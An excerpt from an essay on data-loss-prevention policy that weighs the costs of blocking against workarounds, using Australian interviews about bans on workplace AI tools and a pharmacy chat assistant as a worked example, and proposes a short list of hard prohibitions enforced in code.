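The Australian interviews suggest that blocking AI tools can make unapproved use harder to see. Participants at 26 of the 27 organisations reported such use. Several worried that bans would push staff onto personal devices, where, as one said, "we can't see it at all". Another pointed out that people can photograph their screens. Many organisations therefore offered an approved tool as a substitute, which reduced unapproved use but did not end it.

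The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early and reported no such use. Blocking may have worked there, or staff may have switched to their phones without anyone noticing. The interviews can't show which, because they record only what managers had seen or suspected. They also concern bans on whole tools, so they are only indirect evidence about what people do when a filter masks an address.

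The formula can include workarounds. Let w be the share of blocked leaks that happen anyway through another channel. Blocking then prevents only (1 − w) of the harm, and the rule becomes:

block if p > C / ((1 − w)L + C)

With L = 500, the pharmacy's ban on all addresses stops being worthwhile once w exceeds 80%. A customer has few ways around the assistant, but a pharmacist can easily text an address to a courier from a private phone. The pharmacy would then have no record of the message and no way to correct a mistake.

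An explanation may help. *TrainShield* (2026) criticises data loss prevention software for interrupting people without teaching them why an action is risky, and proposes short training at that moment. The pharmacy's check could at least show the pharmacist that the parcel isn't assigned to this courier yet, and link to the page for assigning it.

### A short list of prohibitions

The table brings together the conditions that favour each kind of rule.

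| Question | Favours a fixed rule | Favours a contextual rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often is this disclosure proper? | Almost never | Often |
| Can the check verify the recipient? | No, or an impostor can easily fake the evidence | Yes, from a login or another reliable record |
| Can anyone repair the harm? | No | Yes, for instance by replacing a key |
| Does the recipient have a legal right to the data? | No | Yes |
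| What will blocked people do? | Give up or ask through a safe channel | Use a channel that nobody monitors |

Most systems handle several kinds of data and recipient, so they need both fixed rules and judgement. All the Australian organisations blocked the Chinese AI system DeepSeek, on government advice, but many monitored other tools or allowed exceptions. Anthropic combines judgement with a few absolute limits for high-stakes behaviour. *Claude's new constitution* says these limits can make a model's actions easier to test.

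The pharmacy could put these prohibitions ahead of its table:

- Never show a password or a full card number in a chat.
- Never show an access key outside the tool that issued it.
- Never give customer data to somebody who hasn't logged in.
- Never send records in reply to an email. Staff have to verify requests from the police through a separate form.
- Never release records in the same session in which somebody changed the account's email address.

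Ordinary code should enforce these rules before the check consults the table, and neither a row in the table nor a language model should be able to override them. The list has to stay short. If staff need an exception to a prohibition every week, the pharmacy should move that case into the table and state the conditions there.

An individual customer may also need a fixed rule. A woman hiding from a violent former partner could ask the pharmacy never to show her address in a chat, even after a correct login, because he may know her password. She would have to confirm deliveries at the counter, but for her a leak could easily be more than 9,900 times as bad as that inconvenience.
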